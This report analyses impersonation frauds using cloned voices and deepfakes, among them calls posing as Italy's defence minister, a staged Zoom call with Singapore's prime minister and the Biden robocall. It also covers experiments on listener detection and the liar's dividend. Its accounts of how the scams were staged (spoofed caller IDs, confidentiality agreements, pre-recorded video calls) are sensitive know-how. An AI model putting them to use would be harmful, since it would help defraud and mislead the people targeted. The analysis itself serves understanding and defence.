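In early February 2025, callers posing as Italian defence minister Guido Crosetto and his staff telephoned some of the country's richest people and asked for help paying ransoms for journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. The targets included the designer Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada and members of the Beretta and Menarini families, and the callers requested about €1 million (Euronews, 2025). Only Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, was known to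 have paid. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that the callers then allegedly asked him for another million.

Italian investigators identified two Dutch suspects, traced nearly all of the money to a Dutch account and froze it within days, so Moratti's loss may have been temporary. The public evidence for a cloned voice is weaker than most headlines imply. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) says only that the callers "allegedly" used one to endorse the requests. Callers also posed as the minister's staff and, according to LaPresse (2025), as a general. The only account of how the fraud came to light is a website's summary, The Day After AI's *AI Scam Hits Italy's Elite with Cloned Defence Minister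 Guido Crosetto Voice*, which is not a strong source. It says that the callers faked the ministry's phone number and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay the money, and that the victim became suspicious after paying and contacted Crosetto.

The Singapore fraud of May 2026 was more elaborate. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim first received a WhatsApp message that showed a photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, and summoned him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email from a Proton Mail address asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It included a letter of guarantee that appeared to be signed by the prime minister and promised repayment within 15 business days. The victim also signed a non-disclosure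 agreement, which gave him a reason not to ask anyone else about the request.

He then joined a Zoom conference that seemed to include the prime minister, the president, another minister, the foreign minister of Canada and representatives of the investment company BlackRock. At the end, the fake prime minister acknowledged his attendance. Afterwards a man posing as a lawyer persuaded him to transfer at least S$4.9 million, which *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) converts to US$3.8 million. The victim later felt something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May, too late to stop the payments.

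Two days later the Singapore Police Force published what it had found in the recording in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The speech did not match the speakers' lips. All of it came through one account rather than from the separate participants, so the police concluded that the fraudsters had recorded it beforehand and laid it over video of the officials. The background was distorted and partly covered the Zoom logo. Because the victim was watching a prepared video, though one that mentioned him, the fake prime minister never had to answer a question.

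In October 2026, Mexican police detained a former official of the state of Michoacán, his wife, their two children and a bodyguard, according to El Imparcial's *Cae Luis Miranda Contreras, exfuncionario de Michoacán, junto con su esposa* (2026). Investigators say the group used cloned voices, messages and official logos to ask politicians and businesspeople for money and to have people placed in public posts. Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) reports that they also asked for government contracts and impersonated officials of the presidency and the Supreme Court. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) instead describes the officials whose voices were cloned as the people extorted, which does not fit well with the Mexican reports. The five face extortion proceedings, according to Update Me's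 *Detienen a familia que usaba IA para suplantar funcionarios y extorsionar* (2026). If prosecutors can show that somebody got a post or a contract this way, it would be the first of these cases in which a cloned voice changed a public decision.

### The six main cases compared

| Person imitated | Channel | What gave it away | Known loss | Evidence of a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmytro Kuleba, September 2024 | Email, then Zoom with Senator Cardin | Pressing questions, out of character | None reported | Suspected by aides; voice matched past meetings |
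| Guido Crosetto, February 2025 | Telephone calls to businesspeople | The payer's later doubts, in one weak account | About €940,000, since frozen | Alleged |
| Susie Wiles, reported May 2025 | Texts and calls to politicians and executives | Wording, and questions to the White House | Her contact list | Suspected |
| Marco Rubio, June 2025 | Signal voicemails and texts | Not public | None reported | State Department's conclusion |
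| Rustem Umerov, reported July 2026 | Email, then a video call with Dokos | The pranksters published it | Candid remarks; secrets disputed | Face probably synthetic; voice unsettled |
| Lawrence Wong, May 2026 | WhatsApp, email, then Zoom with a businessman | The payer's later doubts | At least S$4.9 million | Police found false speech in the footage |

The Singapore case is the only one of the six in which investigators have published signs of fabrication found in a recording, and the only one in which the sound was demonstrably poor.

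### Attacks that nobody has disclosed

These cases became public because suspicious recipients checked with the real person or the authorities, fraud victims complained after losing money, or pranksters publicised their calls to get an audience. If a spy fooled a minister, the call would not become public in any of these ways. Had an intelligence service made the call to Dokos, it would have kept the recording secret, and he might have learned the truth only when he next spoke to the real Umerov.

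The number of known successes is therefore a poor guide to how often such approaches succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 attempts to extract information succeed. If half of the failures become public but only one in ten of the successes does, the public record will contain 45 failures and one success, an apparent success rate of about 2% instead of 10%. Fraud can distort the record in the other direction. If eight of the ten people who lose money complain to the police, but only nine of the 90 who ignore the call mention it, nearly half of the known attempts will be successes.

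Some evidence suggests that many attempts stay hidden. In May 2025 the FBI said the campaign had begun the month before, but by December it had traced the activity back to 2023, so officials had received such messages for more than a year before the first warning. Rubio said that foreign ministers had called his department within days of his taking office in January 2025 to ask whether he had just texted them (Psaledakis, *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*). These texts came months before the Signal account in the cable. The calls also suggest that people at that level check, at least when a message seems odd, though ministers who noticed nothing would not have called.

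Undisclosed attacks are more likely to have obtained information from governments than to have changed their decisions, because a changed decision would be harder to hide. A foreign minister who changed a negotiating position because of a Rubio impersonator would probably mention it to the real Rubio before long, whereas stolen contacts or an indiscreet answer about a negotiation might never come up. That information could still affect a decision indirectly if the other side in a negotiation learned from it how far a government was prepared to go.

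### Whether the voice or the pretext did the work

An impostor has to get a reply, be believed, and then persuade the recipient to do something. A cloned voice helps mainly with being believed. In most of these cases, the impostor got a reply by writing first. The false Kuleba and the false Umerov began with emails, the false Secretary to the Cabinet with a WhatsApp message, and most of the senders the FBI describes with an ordinary text message.

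In the Greek newspaper article *Tabula rasa*, the security researcher Karatrantos (2026) argues that the success of Vovan and Lexus depends less on a perfect deepfake than on social engineering, or manipulating people into lowering their guard. Other cases support his argument. Cardin's caller looked and sounded right but failed because he asked the wrong things. The Singapore film had badly synchronised speech but came with a plausible emergency, a guarantee, a confidentiality agreement and a victim who had dealt with officials before. The two cases are not fully comparable, however. Cardin knew Kuleba, had staff beside him and could question the caller, while the businessman watched recorded speeches and so had fewer chances to detect the imitation.

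Attackers can also impersonate officials without using a voice. The State Department's cable described a separate email campaign that began in April 2025. Companies working with the department attributed it to a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The sender posed as a fictitious State Department official, so there was no familiar voice to copy, and invited scholars, activists, journalists and former officials to a meeting. Accepting involved linking an application to their Gmail accounts, which would have let the sender keep reading their messages. The impostors who posed as Representative John Moolenaar also relied on email.

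The voice can still matter. A Gmail message got Vovan and Lexus their appointment, but the man on the screen convinced Dokos that he was speaking to Umerov. Moratti's callers had a story, a staff and a general, and allegedly still thought it worth imitating the minister. The known cases don't show how much the voice contributed, because nobody sent the same request to similar people with and without it. A perfect detector of synthetic speech might have stopped the call to Dokos, if the voice was synthetic, and perhaps the payment in Singapore, but it would not have stopped the Russian emails. Calling back on a known number would have exposed a false request in any of these forms.

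## Cloned voices in public calls, leaked recordings and advertisements

Public fakes leave more evidence than private approaches, and some have reached thousands of listeners. But there is no good evidence that any of the best-known cases changed an election result, and it is rarely clear whether anyone tried to find out if they changed any votes.

### Reach, belief and changed votes

People often confuse three measures of a fake's effect: reach, belief and changed votes. Reach is the number of people who heard it. Belief is the share of listeners who thought the voice was real. A changed vote means that a listener voted differently or stayed home because of the fake. Call logs and view counts give a rough figure for reach, but measuring belief requires a survey or an experiment. Changed votes are the hardest to establish, because researchers must compare listeners with similar people who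 never heard the fake.

The number of people affected usually shrinks at each step. In an invented example, a recorded call goes to 10,000 people. Half of them listen to it, half of the listeners believe it, and one in 20 of those who believe it skips an election they would otherwise have voted in. The call then reduces turnout by 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 125 votes. That could decide a town council seat but would rarely change the result of a statewide race.

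A fake's effect on votes can also differ from its effect on belief. A loyal supporter may believe a scandalous recording and vote for the politician anyway. An obvious parody may fool nobody but still have some political effect by making a candidate look ridiculous.

### The Biden robocall

The robocalls that imitated President Biden went out on Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised them. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but said Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, reconstructed the operation from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer.

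Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, at 8:57 on Saturday morning. The magician used ElevenLabs text-to-speech software and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. He received $150. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase and thought it would get people's attention. The message urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", which falsely implied that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

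The calls also displayed a false number, which required no AI. Kramer searched federal election filings for the treasurer of a committee asking Democrats to write in Biden, who was not on the ballot. He had the calls show the treasurer's mobile number. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state.

Estimates of the reach differ. The calling company recorded 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. Kramer said he had targeted 5,000 registered Democrats, while Roll Call reported that authorities put the number of recipients at 20,000 or more. The company's figure is the best supported, but it counts calls started, some of which may have gone unanswered. According to Reuters, Kramer said he paid $500 to have the calls sent. Including the magician's fee, that comes to about seven cents a call.

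Some recipients believed the message was from Biden. The first known callback reached the treasurer at about 6:17, two minutes after the calls were due to begin, and ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers came in by about eight o'clock. One woman said she had received a call from President Biden and wanted her name taken off the list. She seems to have accepted the voice as real, but her request doesn't show whether she voted. The White House confirmed on Monday that the recording was fake, so voters who followed the news had a correction before the polls opened.

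The call did not change who won. Biden, a write-in candidate, finished more than 50,000 votes ahead of Phillips, so he would have won even if each of the 9,581 calls had kept one of his supporters at home. The call could still have slightly reduced turnout among the people who received it. A researcher with the call log could in principle measure this by comparing their turnout with that of similar people who were not called, since the file Kramer supplied was labelled as a list of the state's Democratic voters from February 2020, and similar records exist for 2024. The cases against Kramer did not produce such a comparison.

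### Penalties without a finding on turnout

Under the law on false caller identification, the regulator had to show that Kramer intended to deceive, but not that any voter had relied on the message. It set a base penalty of $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total to $6 million because of the gravity of the offence. The regulator therefore fined Kramer for the false phone number and treated the cloned voice as evidence of intent. Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the telephone network, agreed to pay $1 million.

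The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) originally charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, based on 13 residents who received the call. Connecticut Public (2025) reports that the cases were combined into a single trial on 11 counts of each. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him of all 22 counts.

His lawyers made three main arguments (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). They said the national party had not sanctioned the primary, so it was only a straw poll and the suppression law did not apply. They also said that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in that primary. None of these arguments depends on whether the voice convinced anyone, so the acquittal is poor evidence that the call was harmless.

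Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI, but some of his conduct doesn't fit that motive well. On the Monday he sent the magician a news article about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician later said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer kept quiet for a month, until the magician went public. But he also told investigators that he had picked the treasurer partly for her media contacts, which makes more sense if he wanted the calls to be noticed.

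Kramer has also claimed that the rules would never have changed without him. Eighteen days after the calls, the regulator confirmed that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. The timing makes it plausible that the calls had some influence, but the regulator might have ruled the same way without them. If he is right, the best-known political voice clone affected AI policy more clearly than it affected the election it targeted.

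Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, also sued Kramer. He never responded, so this case did not test the call's influence at a trial either. In October 2025, a report to the U.S. District Court (2025) recommended a default judgment against him on all four counts. In November, the court ordered him to pay the voters $22,500. It also barred him from similar schemes, according to Free Speech For People, an advocacy group involved in the case. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay either the voters or the $6 million fine.

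### The Slovak recording

The fake recording most often credited with deciding an election appeared in Slovakia on 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary vote. In it, a voice like that of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation.

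The timing fits the idea of a chokepoint well, because Slovakia's campaign silence in the last 48 hours before a vote made it harder for politicians and the press to answer. At the time, the rules on manipulated media at Meta, which owns Facebook, covered video but not audio alone. Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won about 23% of the vote against 18% for Progressive Slovakia. Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, so the result looked like a sudden reversal.

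But the exit polls are no evidence that the recording worked. The people interviewed had already voted, and they had had two days to hear it. If it had turned voters away from Progressive Slovakia, the exit polls should have picked up the loss, unless many voters concealed their choice. Surveys taken before the recording appeared are a better baseline, and most already had Smer slightly ahead. Smer's final lead was wider than those surveys suggested, so there may have been a late shift, but the figures cannot show what caused it.

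In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) dispute the claim that the Slovak election was the first swung by a deepfake. On their account, the recording was one of many falsehoods in the campaign, and the claim ignores why Slovak voters were unusually receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Many distrusted public institutions and the media, and leading politicians had themselves been spreading such disinformation.

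Smer's lead of nearly 150,000 votes supports them. For the recording to have kept Progressive Slovakia out of first place, it would have had to drive away about that many of the party's voters, or about half as many if they all switched to Smer. Fico also needed two other parties to form a government, so finishing first did not settle who would govern. View counts for particular posts do not show how many voters heard the recording or believed it. De Nadal and Jančárik argue from the political context and do not measure the effect either, so the recording may have moved some votes, but there is no good evidence that it decided the election.

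### The Los Angeles mayoral race of 2026

Candidates and their supporters used synthetic media in several ways during the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race. On 26 October, eight days before the vote, city council member Nithya Raman's campaign filed ethics complaints over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her (Seedorff, 2026, *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints*, FOX 11 Los Angeles). The complaints were against Thrive LA, a super PAC supporting the incumbent, Karen Bass. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate.

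The fullest account is IANS's *Indian American Nithya Raman faces DSA rift, Caruso snub* (2026). Signs advertised a telephone line called "Nithya Raman Realty", where callers heard a synthetic voice speaking as Raman. FOX 11 heard the voice say, "I'm as imaginary as my campaign promises." Raman's campaign said the line broke state laws on deceptive election media and AI disclosure, and accused its makers of hiding who was paying for it. Thrive LA's executive director, Ana Dahan, called it political satire and said, "Nobody would believe it's a real human being." Neither ethics body had ruled when IANS reported the dispute two days later.

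Dahan's defence is about whether callers would believe the line was real, and the joke quoted by FOX 11 supports it, at least for callers who listened that far. The line probably had limited direct reach, since people had to see a sign and decide to ring the number. Coverage of the complaints told many more people about the line, but described it as fake. Raman, who had led Bass by 39% to 28% in a September poll, won the election. The line therefore did not cost her the election, but the result does not show whether any caller changed their mind.

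Earlier in the race, videos supporting another candidate, Spencer Pratt, were not meant to pass as real. TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake* describes a 99-second film in which former vice president Kamala Harris endorses Bass while drinking vodka, Raman appears as a puppet, and Pratt arrives as a superhero. Haskell (2026) reports in *LA mayor's race* that Pratt's supporters, not his campaign, made such videos.

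After losing, Bass said that political pressure on her had grown once AI drew national and foreign attention to Pratt's campaign (interview summarised in Kim (2026), *Karen Bass*). She also blamed the aftermath of the Palisades Fire and voters' wish for change. Defeated candidates are not the best judges of why they lost, but her explanation is about attention and could hold even if no voter mistook the cartoons for real events.

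The clip attributed to Bass herself appeared on 3 December, a month after the vote, so it cannot have affected the result. MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) reports that VeniceIntel, an X account about local crime, posted 23 seconds of a voice said to be Bass's. The voice begins mid-sentence, talking about university campuses, then says that the city can stand to lose some gardeners and cooks because new illegal immigrants will replace them. John Alle, founder of a local group called the Santa Monica Coalition, shared the clip and said that multiple AI sources had verified it.

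By the next morning, the conservative site RedState was treating Bass's lack of a reply as news, under the headline *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners* (Weiss, 2026). Bass answered later that day with a statement that called the clip an AI-generated fake and urged people to verify what they share (reproduced in Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake*, 2026).

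Neither statement is strong evidence. News reports of Alle's claim don't include the names of the tools or their results. General chatbots have no special ability to authenticate a voice, and purpose-built detectors miss some clones. Bass has a motive to disown even a genuine recording. It would help to have the original file, the name of whoever made it, or a date and place that others could check. By 5 December, news outlets had reported no forensic finding either way, so it is not established that the voice is a clone.

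Alle's post also shows almost the reverse of the liar's dividend, since people who want to believe a recording can cite software that judged it genuine. In both cases, the appeal to technology may persuade an audience that cannot check it.

### Clones that campaigns make openly

Some campaigns now publish synthetic voices under their own names. Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'* describes three American examples. The Trump administration allowed an advertisement for the mortgage company Fannie Mae to use a clone of the president's voice. A Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts posted a fake radio advertisement with an AI version of Governor Maura Healey's voice. The National Republican Senatorial Committee had a synthetic version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, speak a sentence that he had given to a news outlet.

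The Schumer video is the hardest to classify. Schumer had not given permission, but the words were his and the video was labelled "AI GENERATED" in the corner of the screen. Nicolas Magalhaes, a Democratic video producer, pointed out that campaigns have always cut and rearranged what opponents said, but that in those cases the opponents "actually spoke those words". His objection has some force even though the quotation was accurate. A printed quotation leaves the tone open, but a cloned voice has to have one, and it can easily make a regretful remark sound gloating, which a fact-checker who compared only the words would miss.

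Labels may not solve this. Megan Sullivan, another Democratic consultant, thought the label on the Schumer video was insufficient and suggested that the committee would not have made the video if a rule had required a proper label. She may be too optimistic, since the committee evidently thought the video was worth making even with some label. Like the EU's marks, a label also does not distinguish honest uses from dishonest ones.

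Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that this spending in the 2026 US midterm elections was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, and that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The increase is so large partly because campaigns spent very little in 2024; the figures imply less than about $63,000. The 2026 total covers all kinds of AI-generated ads, not just those with cloned voices. Because it measures what campaigns paid for an audience, it is a better indication of how many people the ads reached than of how many believed them.

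By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose this, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The uses ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, so many of the unlabelled videos may have misled nobody about anything important. The true unlabelled share could be higher than the count suggests, because researchers are more likely to overlook an AI video that carries no label.

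Opponents have begun to file complaints about AI-generated political advertisements. In August New York's Democratic chair accused Bruce Blakeman, the Republican running for governor, of breaking a state law that requires political messages to disclose clearly any use of AI (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). The following month Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint against the incumbent, Dan Patrick, over two AI attack advertisements (Freemon and Dial, 2026, *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick*). It is unclear whether either set of advertisements used a cloned voice.

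The FBI's election warning of October 2026 concerned money and personal data more than votes. Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* that fraudsters use AI to produce convincing voices, images and messages in the names of candidates and campaigns. They ask for donations, sell goods that never arrive, or offer shares in a "campaign pool" that supposedly pays out if the candidate wins. A candidate's voice is useful for this because supporters already expect to be asked for money. Fraudsters also tell people by text or email that they are not registered to vote and send them to a fake registration page that collects their details.

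### A count of 78 election deepfakes

A collection of cases is a better guide to typical political deepfakes than individual cases, which attract attention because they are alarming. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world that year. They looked at what AI was used for in each case and, for the deceptive ones, estimated what similar content would have cost without it.

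Half of the 78 cases involved no intention to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone to read out his typed messages at meetings with voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor instead would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. One video in the database turned out to show a hired actor and involve no AI.

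They conclude that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier argued the year before. The Biden robocall fits their cost estimate, because a competent impressionist could have read Kramer's script for about $150. The false caller ID would have worked just as well with a human voice.

The review's limits matter more for voices than for the general argument. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed and publicised, and it counts each case once, whether it reached fifty people or five million. Kapoor and Narayanan measured purpose and cost, but not how many people believed a fake or voted differently because of it. The count therefore supports the view that AI was rarely necessary for deception in 2024, but it cannot show by itself that the deception had no effect.

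Their estimate also covers only one fake. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand different recordings, each naming a different town, would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An impressionist can also reveal who hired them. Kramer paid another person to make his recording even though the software was available to anyone, and the public learned who was behind the calls when that person spoke to a reporter.

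## Whether listeners can tell, and whether they come to doubt real speech

Researchers measure how often people believe a cloned voice by playing them a mix of real and synthetic clips and asking which are which. The answers for the real clips can also show whether people have begun to reject genuine recordings. If they have, a politician will find it easier to benefit from calling a real recording fake, which is known as the liar's dividend.

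### The largest listening experiment

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, May 2026) reports the largest such experiment so far. Müller and Choong put a free game online and analysed 35,532 judgments by 1,768 people who had each played at least five rounds. In each round, players could replay one English clip as often as they liked before calling it real or fake, and the game then revealed the answer. The real clips came from three public collections, and the fakes from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. A 2021 version of the game, which Müller also led, used fakes from only 13 systems.

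The game more often picked fakes that earlier players had found difficult. Fakes from a system that players caught 60% of the time came up about four times as often as fakes from one they caught 90% of the time. This lowers average accuracy, but it does not by itself explain the differences between the two versions of the game, because both used the same rule.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 472 | 1,768 |
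| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Synthesis systems | 13 | 138 |
| Accuracy on fake clips | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy on real clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.8% | 68.7% |

Listeners' accuracy on fake clips barely changed, while their accuracy on real clips fell by 8.6 percentage points. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift". In their view, listeners hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they did in 2021 but have come to distrust authentic speech.

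The share of fakes that players caught varied widely between systems. They caught 75.4% of the fakes from an older family of designs, but only 65.9% of those from systems that generate speech piece by piece, as a language model generates text. They caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, where guessing would give 50%. An impostor can choose the system, so the lower figures are the better guide to a present-day attack. One of the commercial services tested belongs to Resemble AI, which employs Müller, though a finding that such services fool people does not make them look safe.

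Hardly any group of players did much better than the rest. Age made no clear difference, and native English speakers had no significant advantage. People who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills scored about 4 points higher than everyone else. Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67.0% in the first five rounds to 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, and then levelled off. Some of that gain may reflect who kept playing, because only 136 people reached round 50.

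### Suspicion and skill

A listener can become more suspicious without any change in overall accuracy. Suppose someone hears 100 real clips and 100 fakes and judges 73 of each correctly, for a total of 146. If this person grows warier and calls ten more clips of each kind fake, they will judge 83 fakes and 63 real clips correctly. The total is still 146, but the listener now rejects 37 genuine recordings instead of 27.

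Better fakes and warier listeners together fit the game's results better than wariness alone, which would have raised accuracy on fakes, when in fact it fell slightly. If the fakes improve, an equally trusting listener might catch only 62 of every 100. If the same listener then becomes warier and calls nine more of every 100 clips of each kind fake, they would catch 71 fakes and reject 36 real clips, almost exactly the 2026 figures. Accuracy on fakes has stayed nearly level only because listeners have become more suspicious as they have become worse at telling fakes from real speech.

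Psychologists use a measure called *d′* to gauge how well listeners tell real speech from fake, separately from how readily they answer "fake". Let *H* be the share of fakes that listeners call fake and *F* the share of real clips that they call fake. Then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who is guessing scores 0. The published figures give a *d′* of about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026. The average of *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*), which measures the leaning towards "fake", rose from almost 0 to 0.10. This calculation is rough because it pools many listeners and clips, but it suggests that people have become both worse at telling real speech from fake and somewhat more suspicious. Müller and Choong partly allow for this when they note that, although the average on fakes held steady, listeners did worse against the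 newest kinds of system.

It is also unclear how much of the players' extra suspicion came from their own attitudes rather than from the recordings. At least two of the three collections of real speech appeared after the 2021 game, so the two groups were not judging the same genuine recordings. A noisy or oddly compressed clip can sound fake to anyone. Müller and Choong cite work by Warren and colleagues in which preconceptions about noise and accents misled listeners.

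Players may even have learned to favour "fake", because they were told the answer after every round and most of the clips they heard appear to have been fake. Müller and Choong designed the game to play a real clip half the time. But if the overall accuracy of 68.7% is a plain average of all judgments, nearly two-thirds of those judgments must have been of fakes. The separate results for newer and older systems imply about the same share.

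The drop in accuracy on real speech is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the public trusts recordings less than it did in 2021. Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would be a much better test. If people misjudged real speech as often in daily life as they did in the game, the harm would be large, because nearly everything they hear is real. Someone who heard 99 genuine recordings and one clone would wrongly doubt about 36 of the genuine ones.

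### Why experiments disagree

Other experiments have given both higher and lower scores. According to Müller and Choong, a 2024 review by Diel and colleagues, covering 56 studies, put accuracy at 62% for audio and 55.5% across all kinds of deepfake. Mai and colleagues found 73% accuracy for speech in 2023, and training helped little. San Segundo and colleagues found that listeners tended to call clips real, whereas players of the 2026 game tended to call them fake. These studies used different voices, systems and instructions, so the gap between 62% and 73% is weak evidence about whether people are improving.

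Whether listeners expect fakes probably matters a great deal. Anyone who opens a game about spotting fakes has been warned, while an official playing a voicemail usually has not. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) draws on truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. If that is right, the game overstates both how many clones an unprepared official would catch and how many real messages they would reject. A warning moves people along the same trade-off as in the example above, so it can help them catch more fakes without improving their judgment.

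Knowing the speaker could make a cloned voice easier or harder to detect. A colleague can compare the voice with a memory of the real one, but may also stop listening critically after recognising it. Senator Cardin's caller sounded like the man Cardin had met, but the questions he asked aroused suspicion. Müller and Choong did not record whether players knew the speakers, so their results cannot show whether a colleague would detect fakes better than a stranger.

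The evidence on how language affects detection is mixed. Mai and colleagues found similar accuracy in English and Mandarin, while San Segundo and colleagues found that language and speaking style affected listeners' answers. Native English speakers had a clearer advantage in the game in 2021 than in 2026. Perhaps newer systems make fewer of the small pronunciation errors that only a native speaker would notice, though nobody has tested this on the data. A diplomat working in a second language may still be at a disadvantage, because fluency helps a listener notice word choices that don't fit the speaker.

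A longer clip gives the system more chances to make a mistake. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of an audible slip, a clip of ten sentences would have a 65% chance of containing at least one. But players of the game could replay a clip as often as they wished, while a listener on a live call has to notice a slip as it happens.

Telephone lines probably make it harder to tell cloned speech from real speech, because they distort real speech and may remove frequencies that contain signs of synthesis. Listeners may blame the line for a clone's flaws if they are trusting, or mistake the line's distortion for a sign of cloning if they are suspicious. In the 2026 game, sound quality varied only because players used different headphones and browsers. The results therefore apply most directly to a stranger who expects fakes and hears a fairly clean clip. That reasonably describes someone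 judging a leaked recording online, but not a minister answering the phone.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on whether politicians gain by calling real evidence fake, conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it.

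In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other blamed the politician's opponents and asked supporters to rally behind the politician. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

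Two of these experiments compared text with video, and the second repeated the first. The table shows the change in support relative to silence, in standard deviations. "No clear effect" means the result could easily have arisen by chance.

| Claim made by the politician | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
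| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the range to above about 58% of respondents. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a claim that the story was misinformation, 32% to 34% said this. That is a large effect for one short statement, although participants answered straight away, and no journalist or opponent had a chance to contradict it.

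Blaming opponents raised support for the politician by 0.28 standard deviations among people of the same party and by 0.17 among people of the other party. These results only partly support Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that a denial's success depends on partisanship. The gain was smaller among people of the other party, but they still gave the politician some benefit of the doubt.

The evidence that the claims worked by changing what people believed is weaker. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The last one asked more directly whether the politician had "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 36%. The claims did not change trust in the media compared with the politician staying silent. Schiff and colleagues also found that claiming nobody can tell what is true beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but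 its lead over an ordinary denial was not statistically significant. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes, so part of what looks like a liar's dividend may be the old benefit of denial. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

The weak results for video suggest that in 2021 and 2022 many people still found real footage hard to dismiss. The one exception came in the later experiment, just after the 2022 elections, when the share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The researchers mention greater awareness, the election and differences between the two samples as possible reasons. They also point out that the statements were not quite equivalent, because the politician only had to deny the story to dismiss the text, but had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake to dismiss the video.

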